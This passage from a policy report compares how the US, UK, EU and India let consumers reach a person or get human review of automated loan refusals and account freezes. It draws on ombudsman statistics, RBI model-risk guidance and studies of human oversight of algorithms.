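The check appears to apply fixed rules to the customer's answers on the complaint form, rather than use AI to judge the merits. Customers state on the form whether a court has dealt with the complaint or is still considering it, whether they are using a lawyer, and whether the RBI Ombudsman has already handled the same grievance. According to the form, certain answers will prevent registration. The clause limits the check to whether the scheme can accept the complaint.

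Fixed rules can still reject a valid complaint if the customer misunderstands a question. For example, a fraud victim whose case has led to a criminal trial might reasonably tick yes to the form's question about whether the complaint is "pending before any court", even though the scheme expressly allows complaints where the only other proceedings are criminal. A system that checks only the box would miss the mistake, which an official reading her account would probably spot.

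Clause 12(1) refers to all the conditions in clause 10, including the commercial judgment exclusion. The form has no box for that exclusion, so software would have to interpret the customer's description to apply it. The words "limited" and "basic" suggest that the RBI does not intend software to do this. If the RBI did extend the check that far, software could reject a customer's complaint about a loan refusal that was itself automated.

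A customer whose complaint the system rejects cannot appeal, because there is no award. She can probably file again with the right answers, since the bar on repeat complaints covers only those pending, settled or decided on their merits. She could also send the complaint by email or post to the RBI's central intake centre in Chandigarh. The centre also checks whether the scheme covers the complaint, and can reject it, but it considers her full submission as well as the boxes.

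The RBI also runs a phone line. Staff answer calls from 8am to 10pm, Monday to Saturday except on national holidays, in English, Hindi and ten regional languages. At other times, callers reach only an automated voice. The staff cannot accept a complaint or overturn a rejection, but they could tell the fraud victim how to file a complaint.

### How many complaints get through?

The RBI's latest figures, published on 2 December 2026, cover the year to March 2026 and so describe the 2021 scheme (EconoTimes, *RBI Releases Annual Report of the Ombudsman Scheme, 2025-26*, 2026). According to Business Standard, the RBI's 24 ombudsman offices received 367,855 complaints, up 24% from the year before. Complaints about non-bank lenders and other non-bank finance companies rose fastest, by 44%.

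The offices closed 377,001 complaints, including some left over from the previous year. IANS reports that they dismissed 42.76% of these, or about 161,000, as non-maintainable, meaning the complaints did not meet the scheme's conditions. Of the other 216,000 or so, 48.23% ended in a settlement, conciliation or mediation. The offices rejected 45.25% of that group, mainly because they found no deficiency in service. A little over a quarter of all closed complaints therefore ended in some form of agreement.

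Legality Simplified's *Annual Report of Ombudsman Scheme, 2024-25* gives a settlement rate of 51.91% for the previous year, so the rate fell slightly as complaints increased. A settlement is not necessarily a win for the customer, who may accept a small payment to end the dispute.

Most complaints fail before they reach an ombudsman's office. *RBI Ombudsman complaints rise 13.6% in FY25* (Varier, 2025) reports that the scheme received 1.33 million complaints in the year to March 2025. Only 296,321 of them, fewer than one in four, reached the offices that year. The intake centre received 911,384 complaints and closed 776,336 of them, or 85%, as non-maintainable, according to Outlook Money. FintechBizNews' *81.53% Of Complaints Were Against Banks* reports that the offices received 108,331 complaints through the centre and 187,990 directly from the portal.

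Some of the submissions the centre closed were not complaints, and the scheme excludes anyone who has not yet complained to the firm, so these numbers are not proof that the RBI turns away many people with good cases. But if even 2% of these closures had been wrong, more than 15,000 valid complaints would have gone no further that year.

Loans were the subject of 32% of the complaints the ombudsman offices received in the latest year, more than any other category. The loan category includes disputes about debt collectors and existing loans as well as new applications, so the figure does not measure how many people complained about a refusal, or how many of those refusals a machine made.

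## Would India's planned AI rules put a person behind the decision itself?

India's new rules on AI models call for banks and lenders to have people oversee the models, but they do not appear to let a refused applicant ask for a person to decide again. The RBI issued them on 3 December 2026 as guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from a model that is wrong, out of date or misused. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026), people should be able to intervene in AI systems, override them and shut them down. In a June draft, the RBI also wanted customers to be able to switch from an AI system to a person. EconoTimes does not mention that provision, so it is unclear whether the final guidance includes it.

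India's data protection law has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, but separate rules on digital lending give people who borrow through an app a grievance officer to contact.

### What the RBI's committee recommended

Much of the thinking behind the guidance comes from the August 2025 report on the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence (FREE-AI). An eight-member committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India wrote the report. Its members included academics, officials, a lawyer and executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft.

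The committee set out seven principles. Under one, "People First", AI can support decisions but "final authority should rest with humans", who should be able to override it. Another, "Innovation over Restraint", favours responsible innovation over caution when other things are equal. The two principles conflict if a lender can offer small loans cheaply only when no person reads the refusals.

The committee suggested matching human oversight to risk. Chatbots and fraud detection would be medium risk. Credit underwriting would be high risk, as would AI agents that make financial decisions or move customers' money. Firms could let AI handle some routine or low-risk tasks alone but would keep human oversight for the rest.

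The woman's loan refusal and the man's frozen account would therefore both call for oversight, but a person would not necessarily look at either case. For example, the committee suggested that people check a sample of a model's decisions, perhaps 1%, to catch whether it is gradually getting worse.

The report is more specific about conversations with AI. Its explanatory text says that firms should disclose AI and that customers "should always have the option to switch to human representatives". It also says customers should be able to take any AI-related problem to a person through an accessible process. However, the numbered recommendation on consumer protection asks for "accessible recourse mechanisms" and does not mention a human, so a firm could comply with its wording without offering one.

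The committee also wrote that customers must have effective redress for AI decisions, and that firms must compensate customers harmed by an AI incident. But it did not say that the human representative should have the power to change a decision.

### What firms were doing in 2025

The Reserve Bank of India surveyed 612 banks, non-bank lenders and other firms for the committee between February and May 2025. Together they held nearly 90% of the sector's assets. Only 127, about 21%, were using or developing AI. Those firms reported 583 applications, of which 15.6% were for customer support, the most common use, and 13.7% were for credit underwriting.

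Of those 127 firms, 28% relied on a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person takes part before the system's output has any effect. The other 72% did not necessarily let AI make decisions about customers, since many firms were using it to find sales leads or answer simple questions, where there may have been no decision to review.

More worryingly, only 18% of the 127 firms surveyed kept audit logs, and 15% used tools that help explain a model's results. If a refused applicant complained months later, a reviewer at a firm with neither might have little information about why the application was refused. Firms' practices may have changed considerably since early 2025.

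### "Should" and "shall" in the draft guidance

On 24 June the RBI (2026) invited comments on a draft called *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*. The draft covers banks, non-bank lenders of all sizes and credit bureaus, but does not list non-bank issuers of wallets and prepaid cards. Its definition of "model" is broad enough to include a spreadsheet that sets loan rates, even if the firm doesn't consider it a model.

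Almost every duty in the draft uses the word "should".

| Subject | Wording in the June draft | Does it involve a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Results of a firm's models | The firm "is accountable" | No |
| Harmful models | The firm "should not use" them | No |
| Complaints about consumer-facing models | The firm's complaints process "should also address" them | Not specified |
| Telling users they are dealing with AI | Disclosures "should be provided" | No |
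| Switching to human assistance | The option "should be provided" | Yes, if the customer asks |
| Oversight of AI models | The firm "should establish" it | Yes, but the customer may never meet them |
| Conflict with the RBI's binding Directions | The Directions "shall prevail" | No |

The first three rows include the draft's entire two-sentence section on consumer protection and grievances. One sentence prohibits firms from using any model that harms consumers. Taken literally, that could rule out every credit model, since any refusal can hurt someone. The RBI presumably meant unjustified harm, but did not define it. The other sentence covers complaints about "consumer facing" models, and a lender might argue that a model that calculates scores in the background is not consumer facing.

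The RBI's wording was stronger in its 2024 draft, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*, which set out principles that "shall be adopted" by firms. The 2026 draft covered many more kinds of model, but the RBI presented it as guidance to "assist" firms.

Some accounts made the 2026 draft sound stricter than it was. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, wrote in its *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) that customers "must" have the option of human assistance. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported that no AI model should operate unless the firm could shut it down immediately. The draft itself lists a kill switch among the safeguards that firms "should" establish.

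Even so, a customer could argue before the RBI Ombudsman that the guidance makes human assistance part of the service a bank must provide.

### Switching to a person

Under the June draft, the bank should have let the man with the frozen account switch from its chatbot to a person. The relevant paragraph covers AI models that have an "interface with customers". Unlike the EU's rules on chatbots and blocked cards, it applies whatever the customer wants to discuss.

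The draft does not specify how quickly the person must answer or during what hours. It also doesn't require that person to have any authority over the account, so the man would be able to reach a person but would not get a human review of the decision.

The woman would gain less, because she has already reached a helpline worker and the scoring model that turned her down may not have an interface with customers. According to DSCI's brief, the duty to disclose AI also covers systems that drive decisions about customers, but the draft's wording is narrower.

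### Overseeing automated decisions

The draft's section on human oversight expressly covers automated decisions. It lets firms choose among several arrangements, including a human "in the loop", such as an underwriter who approves each refusal, and a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. A lender with a human "on the loop" could keep refusing applicants automatically while a risk officer watched the refusal rate.

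The people doing this work should understand the model well enough to challenge and override it. Firms should also account for automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily) and the fatigue of making many decisions. But the woman has no way to ask these people to reconsider her application, as is also the case under the EU's AI Act.

An employee could use an override to lift the freeze on the man's account. A kill switch would stop the fraud-monitoring system from freezing more accounts but would not release his wages. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the draft has no exception for fraud detection, so the bank should at least have had someone overseeing the system that froze his account.

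The oversight provisions apply to AI and machine learning, but the draft defines neither term. The committee's survey counted simple rule-based systems as AI, and most respondents largely relied on those or on moderately complex machine learning. A lender that scores applicants with a fixed points table might say it does not use AI. The draft's general rules on testing models would still apply to it, but the rules on human oversight would not.

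The RBI also wanted firms to set higher explainability standards for AI models that significantly affect customers. If a firm could not fully explain a model, it should add controls, such as checking the model's outputs before using them. But the draft does not require the firm to give the applicant an explanation. The woman might still not find out that her cleared debt was the problem, even if the bank's staff could see it.

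The RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, defended human oversight of AI in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Human oversight will remain critical even as banks embrace AI* (2026). He also defended wider use of AI, saying that it can approve loans that humans would have turned down, according to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*. The committee had made a similar argument about people with little credit history, whom a model might assess from their utility payments or mobile phone use. This is a reason not to make an employee approve every loan, but a much weaker reason not to let refused applicants ask for a review, because reviewing refusals would leave the model's approvals in place.

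### From the draft to the final guidance

According to EconoTimes, the final guidance keeps the draft's main points on oversight. Firms remain accountable for models they buy from outside companies, and reviewers should look for anomalies in a model's decisions. The article uses "should" for these duties, as the draft did. The RBI added that it may issue further AI-specific requirements, but gave no timetable.

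There appears to be no public record of what respondents objected to. The RBI published a statement on feedback when it finalised its internal ombudsman rules, but it does not seem to have done so for this draft. DSCI welcomed the draft and listed areas where it expected comments before the 24 July deadline, including customer disclosure, the design of human oversight, the practicality of kill switches and whether the requirements suited firms of different sizes. DSCI thought the draft was complex or unclear in these areas, but its list is not evidence that anyone opposed letting customers switch to a person.

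### Does Indian data law limit automated decisions?

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 does not give people a right to refuse an automated decision or to have a human review it. It does require a firm to ensure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if the firm is likely to use it for a decision affecting the person. The woman could argue that her bank broke this rule by relying on a record that still showed her debt as unpaid. She could make the same argument if a loan officer had refused her.

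People can also ask a firm to correct data they agreed to let it use, but the Act does not require a lender to reconsider a refusal after correcting the data behind it.

The Act comes closer to guaranteeing a human contact. Firms must publish the details of a contact who can answer questions about how they use personal data. At firms the government designates as "significant", this contact is a data protection officer, who must be an individual. Other firms need only name a "person", which the Act defines to include companies, so a human may not have to reply.

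The government published the rules under the Act in November 2025, and most of the duties on firms are due to start 18 months later, in May 2027. The rules allow a firm up to 90 days to respond to a grievance about personal data. Significant firms must also check that their algorithms are unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

### The grievance officer for digital loans

The RBI's Digital Lending Directions, as issued in May 2025, are firmer and require lenders to appoint a "nodal grievance redressal officer" for complaints about digital loans. Lenders must also make sure any outside company dealing with borrowers on their behalf does the same. They must display the officers' contact details prominently on their websites and apps. Borrowers also get the details in the key facts statement, a summary of the loan's terms.

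A borrower stuck with a lender's chatbot therefore has a specific official to contact. The Directions set no deadline for the officer to speak to the borrower and do not give the officer power to overturn a lending decision. They refer to complaints from borrowers, so a lender might argue that they do not cover the woman, who never got her loan. They would not help the man, because his complaint is about a frozen account, not a loan.

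The RBI's digital lending rules also require lenders to make their credit assessments auditable. The FREE-AI committee suggested applying this requirement to AI so that regulators can examine credit models and people can oversee them. In August 2026 the RBI urged non-bank lenders to strengthen complaint handling and comply with both the digital lending rules and the data protection law, according to *RBI seeks NBFC feedback on revolving credit rules* (Sen, 2026).

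## Does putting a human in the process change outcomes?

Human reviewers change some outcomes, but they miss many errors and add some of their own. They tend to do better when they have enough time, information the system lacked and a reason to question its recommendation. Customers are good at spotting a wrong fact in the explanation of a refusal but much worse at noticing that the system ignored something relevant. UK financial firms uphold more than half of the complaints they close, and the Financial Ombudsman Service upholds about 30% of those it resolves, but neither figure measures how often automated decisions are wrong.

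### Do reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The bankers' pay depended on what one of their chosen applicants had repaid, so they had a reason to choose well.

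Some professionals decided alone, and others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system did not use gender or nationality, while the "generic" one used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers warned participants that relying on the generic system could lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it as readily as the fair one. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, and those who used the generic system favoured men.

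Participants often overrode the AI, though. Even when a system graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. The researchers concluded that participants were reluctant to take a machine's advice and overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. Frequent disagreement therefore doesn't mean that a bank's reviewers are correcting its system's errors, though the bank could use it to argue that their involvement is meaningful.

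Participants saw only six facts about each applicant and could not ask questions or examine documents. A study of debt cases in Los Angeles is closer to checking a real file. When a borrower does not respond to a debt claim, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, an order to pay without a contested hearing. Court staff check the creditor's paperwork first. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment. The audit found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed too late, and that in 10% the judgment should have been for less money.

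These reviewers were trained lawyers, independent of the creditor, but they had about four minutes on average to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers' assistants spent 14 minutes on each case. The errors were in creditors' filings, not in an AI system's output, but an underwriter with a queue of disputed refusals would face similar time pressure.

### Is the machine sometimes better?

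Worledge and colleagues also built an AI assistant to check the same files and tested it with 66 law students. Students who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those without it, and 25.9% faster. But the AI alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements tested. If a review only involves comparing documents with fixed rules, a customer might get a better answer from software.

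Scienaptic, which sells AI lending software, describes a randomised study by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams in which loans underwritten by machine were 10.2% more profitable than those underwritten by people. Scienaptic has a commercial interest in that result. Profit is also a poor measure of whether a refusal was fair, because a lender rarely finds out whether someone it turned away would have repaid.

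Averages can also hide large differences between reviewers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. In another study, some judges outperformed the algorithm, but a customer who asks for a human review cannot choose the reviewer.

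### When does review work?

Loan officers seem to add the most value when they have information the model lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that lends to small businesses and lets its officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used "soft information", which is hard to put into a database, such as an owner's account of why sales fell. They added less when they were mentally tired, distrusted algorithms in general or had interests that conflicted with the company's.

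Giving reviewers more information can help if they have to engage with it. In a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (*1 + 1 > 2?*) found that staff made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu describes another lending experiment, in which loan officers were more accurate and fairer when the researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations.

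The form of the explanation also matters. The assistant in the Los Angeles study linked each recommendation to a passage or table in the case file so a reviewer could check it quickly, but the students still accepted some wrong recommendations. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI system adapted the written analysis it showed to people making decisions. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, participants who received the adapted analysis made the recommended decision less often than people who worked alone and never saw the recommendation.

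Better AI can make human reviewers less careful, because someone who rarely finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés with AI systems of different quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately. Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. If a bank asks staff to approve every decision an accurate model makes, they may therefore do very little checking.

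In most of these experiments, people saw an AI recommendation before deciding. The EU and UK rights usually let a customer ask for a review after the decision and say what went wrong. Someone reviewing the woman's loan refusal would know which fact to check and have proof of payment that the model never saw. The small-business study suggests that a person is most useful in cases like this, but none of these experiments tested a customer's appeal.

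### Can human oversight excuse a bad system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can detect errors, which people generally can't do. He argues that such policies can do harm, because they give agencies false confidence in faulty systems and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by blaming the employee who was supposed to catch the problem.

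Green was writing about governments, but a bank has similar incentives. If its model often misreads cleared debts, the bank could defend the model by saying a person reviews every complaint. The reviewer would fix the few cases customers noticed, and the bank might never repair the model.

He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the system. A regulator could ask lenders for similar evidence. For example, a lender could slip files with known errors into its reviewers' queue and count how many of the errors they catch.

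But approving a system in advance does not help someone it has already refused. Even a well-tested model will sometimes receive a wrong credit file, and a person who can look at the customer's proof could then correct the decision. Green's criticism is strongest against rules that count an employee's presence as the safeguard, and weaker against a right to have someone reconsider a particular case, provided the firm also looks for patterns in the cases it reverses.

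The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has raised related doubts. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats several common beliefs as assumptions that need checking, including that human operators have the authority to decide and that explanations improve their oversight.

### Can customers tell when to ask for a review?

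A right to review on request depends on the customer noticing that something is wrong. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the FCA, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested how well people spot such problems. They showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications, each with the applicant's details, the result and an explanation of the algorithm's decision. Participants imagined they were the applicant, accepted or challenged each decision, and earned money for correct answers.

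Two decisions were correct and three were wrong refusals. In the first wrong refusal, the algorithm used false data showing a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In the second, it used only one factor, past debt collection, and left out an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. The most detailed covered only the data the algorithm had used, but also gave how much each item mattered and the exact rule behind the decision.

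| Result | Simplest explanation | Most detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overall | 82% | 75% |
| Challenged the refusal based on false data | 92% | 92% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 76% |

The detailed explanation made people more confident but less accurate. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information may make an error harder to find, and that a stated rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of whether the rule made sense. The simplest explanation also showed participants data that the algorithm had ignored, which may have made the omission easier to notice.

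These results are encouraging for the woman with the cleared debt, because almost all participants caught her kind of error. But the participants saw the correct facts next to the explanation, along with a warning that the algorithm could make mistakes. Her bank gave her no such explanation, and an applicant who had forgotten an old debt might not know what to check.

In the experiment, about 94% of participants accepted the correct refusal, whichever explanation they saw. This may reassure lenders who worry that explaining refusals would lead every refused applicant to appeal. Real applicants have more at stake, though, and would probably challenge more often. The researchers also defined a wrong decision using their own simplified model of who would miss a payment, and real lenders consider more than that.

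In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice suggested explaining to customers how much different data would have changed the result. The study did not directly test this kind of explanation. It might help people spot a false entry, but they would not necessarily learn from it what the system had left out.

Some people will not object even when they are told how. In the Los Angeles court, only 6% of people sued over a debt respond to the claim, according to research that Worledge and colleagues cite. A lender that relies on customers to find its mistakes will probably leave many uncorrected.

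### How often does a complaint change the result?

In the second half of 2025, UK firms closed 1.72 million complaints and found for the customer in 55.54% of them, according to the FCA (2026). They paid an average of £215 on each complaint they upheld. They closed about 45% of complaints within three days and took longer than eight weeks on fewer than 6%.

Those figures leave out complaints that firms report separately as consumer credit, so they provide little information about refused personal loans. They also do not record whether a person or software handled the complaint. An upheld complaint about a rude employee or a late letter counts the same as a reversed decision.

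Outside adjudication can change the result of a complaint even after the firm has given its answer. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* gives an uphold rate of 30% of resolved cases for the year to March 2026, down from 34% the year before. The service counts a complaint as upheld if the outcome changed in the customer's favour.

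The rate varies by product. Financial Planning Today reports that in the same year the service upheld 57% of complaints about self-invested personal pensions and 44% of those about investment advice. *Ombudsman backs consumers in over half of home insurance claims* (Visavadia, 2026) describes research by the consumer group Which? that found a rate above 50% for home insurance. There appears to be no published rate for complaints about automated decisions.

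A changed outcome may also come too late to help much. Between April and June 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service closed 51% of cases within three months of starting an investigation. That was an improvement on the year before, but still far too slow for the man with the frozen account.

### Why uphold rates are not error rates

Suppose a lender's system refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly. A hundred ask for a review, and the reviewer correctly reverses 40 of the refusals. The reversal rate is 40%, eight times the system's error rate of 5%, and 460 people still don't have a loan they should have been given. If the lender had fixed all the obvious mistakes before anyone complained, the reversal rate might have been very low, because only the harder cases would have been left.

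The same thing happens between the firm and the ombudsman. Firms closed about 3.5 million complaints in 2025, by the FCA's count, while the ombudsman received 214,600 in the year to March 2026, or about one for every 16 or 17. The real share is smaller, because the ombudsman's total includes consumer credit complaints that the FCA's leaves out. Customers who got what they wanted from the firm had no reason to go further. Others stopped because they knew their case was weak, or because they lacked the time or energy to pursue a strong one.

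Outcomes also vary with who brings the complaint. The Financial Ombudsman Service says it upheld around 37% of cases that consumers brought themselves in the year to March 2025, compared with 27% of those brought by professional representatives, such as claims firms. It began charging these representatives in April 2025 to encourage them to prepare their cases better.

A single type of complaint can also shift the overall uphold rate. The rate fell to 26% between April and June 2026, but it was 30% without complaints about car finance commission. Many of those complaints were on hold because of legal challenges, and the service had not upheld the ones it could close, so the fall doesn't show that firms had become fairer. India's settlement figures are similarly hard to interpret because most complaints there never reach an ombudsman's office.

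To find the true error rate, someone has to re-examine a sample of all decisions, including those customers didn't complain about. The Los Angeles audit did this for debt judgments, and a bank or its regulator could do it for loan refusals. The reviewers would need to work without seeing the original result, or they might simply agree with it.

### Do customers want a person?

The research firm Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, and 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. The survey covered many industries and predates today's AI, so it is better evidence of what people fear than of how they would rate a current system that solved their problem.

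In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to give customers investment advice either from AI alone or from AI with a banker who had the final say. Involving the banker did not make the advice worse, and it made customers more likely to follow the advice, especially for riskier investments. Customers ended up better off as a result.

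According to the researchers, customers followed the joint advice mainly because having a person involved appealed to them emotionally, not because they thought the advice was more accurate. That appeal is a benefit if the advice is good. But a customer may be just as reassured by an employee who reads out a wrong decision, which gives some support to Green's concern about false confidence.

### What happens when firms cut human support?

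Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for "buy now, pay later" loans, made one of the strongest claims for replacing staff. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents.

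The company reported these figures itself, and many of the chats were probably about simple matters such as refunds and payment dates. Still, a customer who wants to know when a payment is due gains nothing by waiting nine more minutes for a person to answer.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that the quality of service had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always speak to a person. Its AI assistant continued to handle a large share of inquiries.

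Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed course faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union disputed this, saying calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting it had not properly considered whether it still needed the roles.

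In both cases, managers appear to have underestimated how much work would be left for people once AI had taken the routine questions. The customers who still need help tend to have complicated problems, which take longer. Two cases are too few to establish how often automation fails, however, and firms that succeed in replacing staff attract less attention.

Poor customer support can also move costs elsewhere. *AFCA reveals pressures behind banking and finance complaints surge* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reports that Australia's financial ombudsman partly blames shortcomings in support for a rise in banking disputes. Firms' wider use of AI may or may not have contributed, but a dispute that an employee could have settled in one call costs far more if an ombudsman has to investigate it.

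Reviewing decisions on request need not be very expensive. If each review took 14 minutes, like the careful checks in the Los Angeles study, 1,000 requests a month would take about 233 hours, or roughly two full-time employees. Training, management and difficult cases would add to that, and the total depends on how many customers ask. A staffed line for urgent problems costs money even when nobody calls.

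## How do the four regimes treat the same consumer?

The woman whose bank refused her a loan gets the most help in the EU, where she can ask for a person to review the decision even if a loan officer took part in it. The man with the frozen account gets too little help in all four jurisdictions, because no general rule now in force guarantees him a person who can lift the freeze before his rent is due on Monday. An ombudsman in the UK or India can order his bank to act, but that takes weeks or months.

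| | Access to a person | Review by a person | Outside adjudication | Must the consumer ask? | Deadline | Binding force now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Only at nationwide credit bureaus and most mortgage servicers | Some refused loan modifications; Colorado from 1 January 2027 | Courts; no general financial ombudsman | Yes for a review; notices of refusal are automatic | 30 days for a refusal notice; usually 30 for a credit file dispute | Statutes and regulations bind; the CFPB withdrew its Section 1034(c) opinion |
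| UK | Not guaranteed, but the FCA thinks some problems will probably need it | Significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement | Financial Ombudsman Service | Yes | Normally one month for a review; 15 business days or eight weeks for a complaint | Statute and FCA rules bind; guidance on human support does not |
| EU | When buying some financial services online; for blocked cards, probably from late 2028 | Solely automated decisions, and credit assessments that involve automated processing | Data protection authorities and courts; other bodies vary by country | Yes | Normally one month under the GDPR; none for credit reviews | The GDPR binds firms directly; directives need national law |
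| India | Named complaints officers, with no deadline to answer | Complaints that larger firms mean to reject | RBI Ombudsman, but not for commercial decisions | Only by complaining; the internal review is then automatic | 30 days for the firm's answer | Complaint rules bind; the guidance on AI models mostly says "should" |

The table covers a customer and a firm in the same place. The OECD's *Thematic risks, policy responses and actions* (2026), part of its survey of consumer finance risks, reports that Slovenia and the United Arab Emirates find complaints more complex when firms sell digital services across borders.

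### The refused borrower

In the US, Regulation B requires the bank to give the woman specific reasons for refusing her, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the credit bureau to investigate her dispute. Nobody at the bank has to reconsider her application, even after the bureau corrects her file. If she lives in Colorado, from 1 January 2027 she can ask for human review to the extent commercially reasonable. Otherwise, she can get an outside ruling only from a court. She could sue over missing or false reasons, or over discrimination, but not over the bank's refusal to reconsider.

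In the UK, Article 22C requires the bank to explain an automated refusal and, if the consumer asks, to have a person reconsider it. She has neither right if a loan officer played a meaningful part in the decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the UK's 2025 Act also narrowed the separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" so that it covers only decisions within Article 22C. A bank that can show meaningful human involvement therefore does not have to provide that information either.

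A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) calls the new definition of a solely automated decision a loophole. It uses consumer credit as a case study to argue that data protection law alone can no longer hold UK lenders to account for algorithmic decisions. The criticism is fair about data law, but a refused applicant can also take her case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whether a person or a machine refused her. She is more likely to win compensation than a loan.

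In the EU, Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive requires the lender to explain its assessment and review the decision on request, even if a loan officer was involved. If her country has not yet transposed the directive, she can use Article 22 of the GDPR, provided the decision was solely automated. After the SCHUFA ruling, the credit agency may also owe her an explanation. A data protection authority can hear her complaint for free, but it decides whether the firms followed data law, not whether she should get the loan.

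The meaning of words such as "review" in these rights is still open to dispute. In a thesis comparing EU and US law, which includes credit scoring among its case studies, Yazgan (2026) similarly finds that the EU has strong rights but ambiguous provisions, while fragmented state rules leave significant gaps in the US.

India's data protection law gives the consumer no right to an explanation of an automated refusal. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write that the RBI's digital lending rules require lenders to tell a borrower the key factors in an automated decision. That would help her, but their own comparison table lists "data rights only" for India, and a lender could argue that the rules don't cover an applicant it turned down because she never became a borrower.

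If she complains to a large bank, its internal ombudsman must examine the complaint before the bank can reject it, and she can then go to the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) Ombudsman. Both can consider whether the bank handled her application badly, but neither is likely to get her the loan. If her lender falls outside the ombudsman scheme, one of the RBI's Consumer Education and Protection Cells may deal with the complaint.

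In all four places, she may struggle to prove that the refusal was wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries, covering credit, jobs, housing and other matters. Among the cases that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they obtained none. Stewart counted any settlement of $50,000 or more as a success.

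As Stewart acknowledges, the gap does not show that getting evidence helps claimants win. Claimants with stronger cases or more money may be more likely to get it. A single researcher classified every case, and the study left out everyone who gave up before bringing a formal challenge.

Stewart proposes letting people test a system with changed data without seeing how it works. The woman could then find out whether she would have got the loan if her file had shown the debt as paid. None of the four regimes requires a bank to run that test for her. The nearest equivalent is the kind of explanation the EU court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

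### The customer with a frozen account

No general federal rule in the US requires the man's bank to let him speak to a person, but regulators may treat a complete lack of support as an unfair practice. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Block, which runs the payments app Cash App, describes customers in nearly the same position. Until February 2021, the phone number on the back of Block's card led to a recorded message that sent callers back to the app. Some customers searched online for another number and reached fraudsters, who took over their accounts.

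When Block froze an account, it gave only a general statement that the customer had broken its terms. It introduced an appeals process in about 2021 but did not tell customers about it when it froze their accounts. Even when an appeal succeeded, Block regularly took weeks to lift the freeze. The CFPB found the lack of effective support unfair, partly because people without access to their money could not pay their bills. Block accepted the order without admitting the findings.

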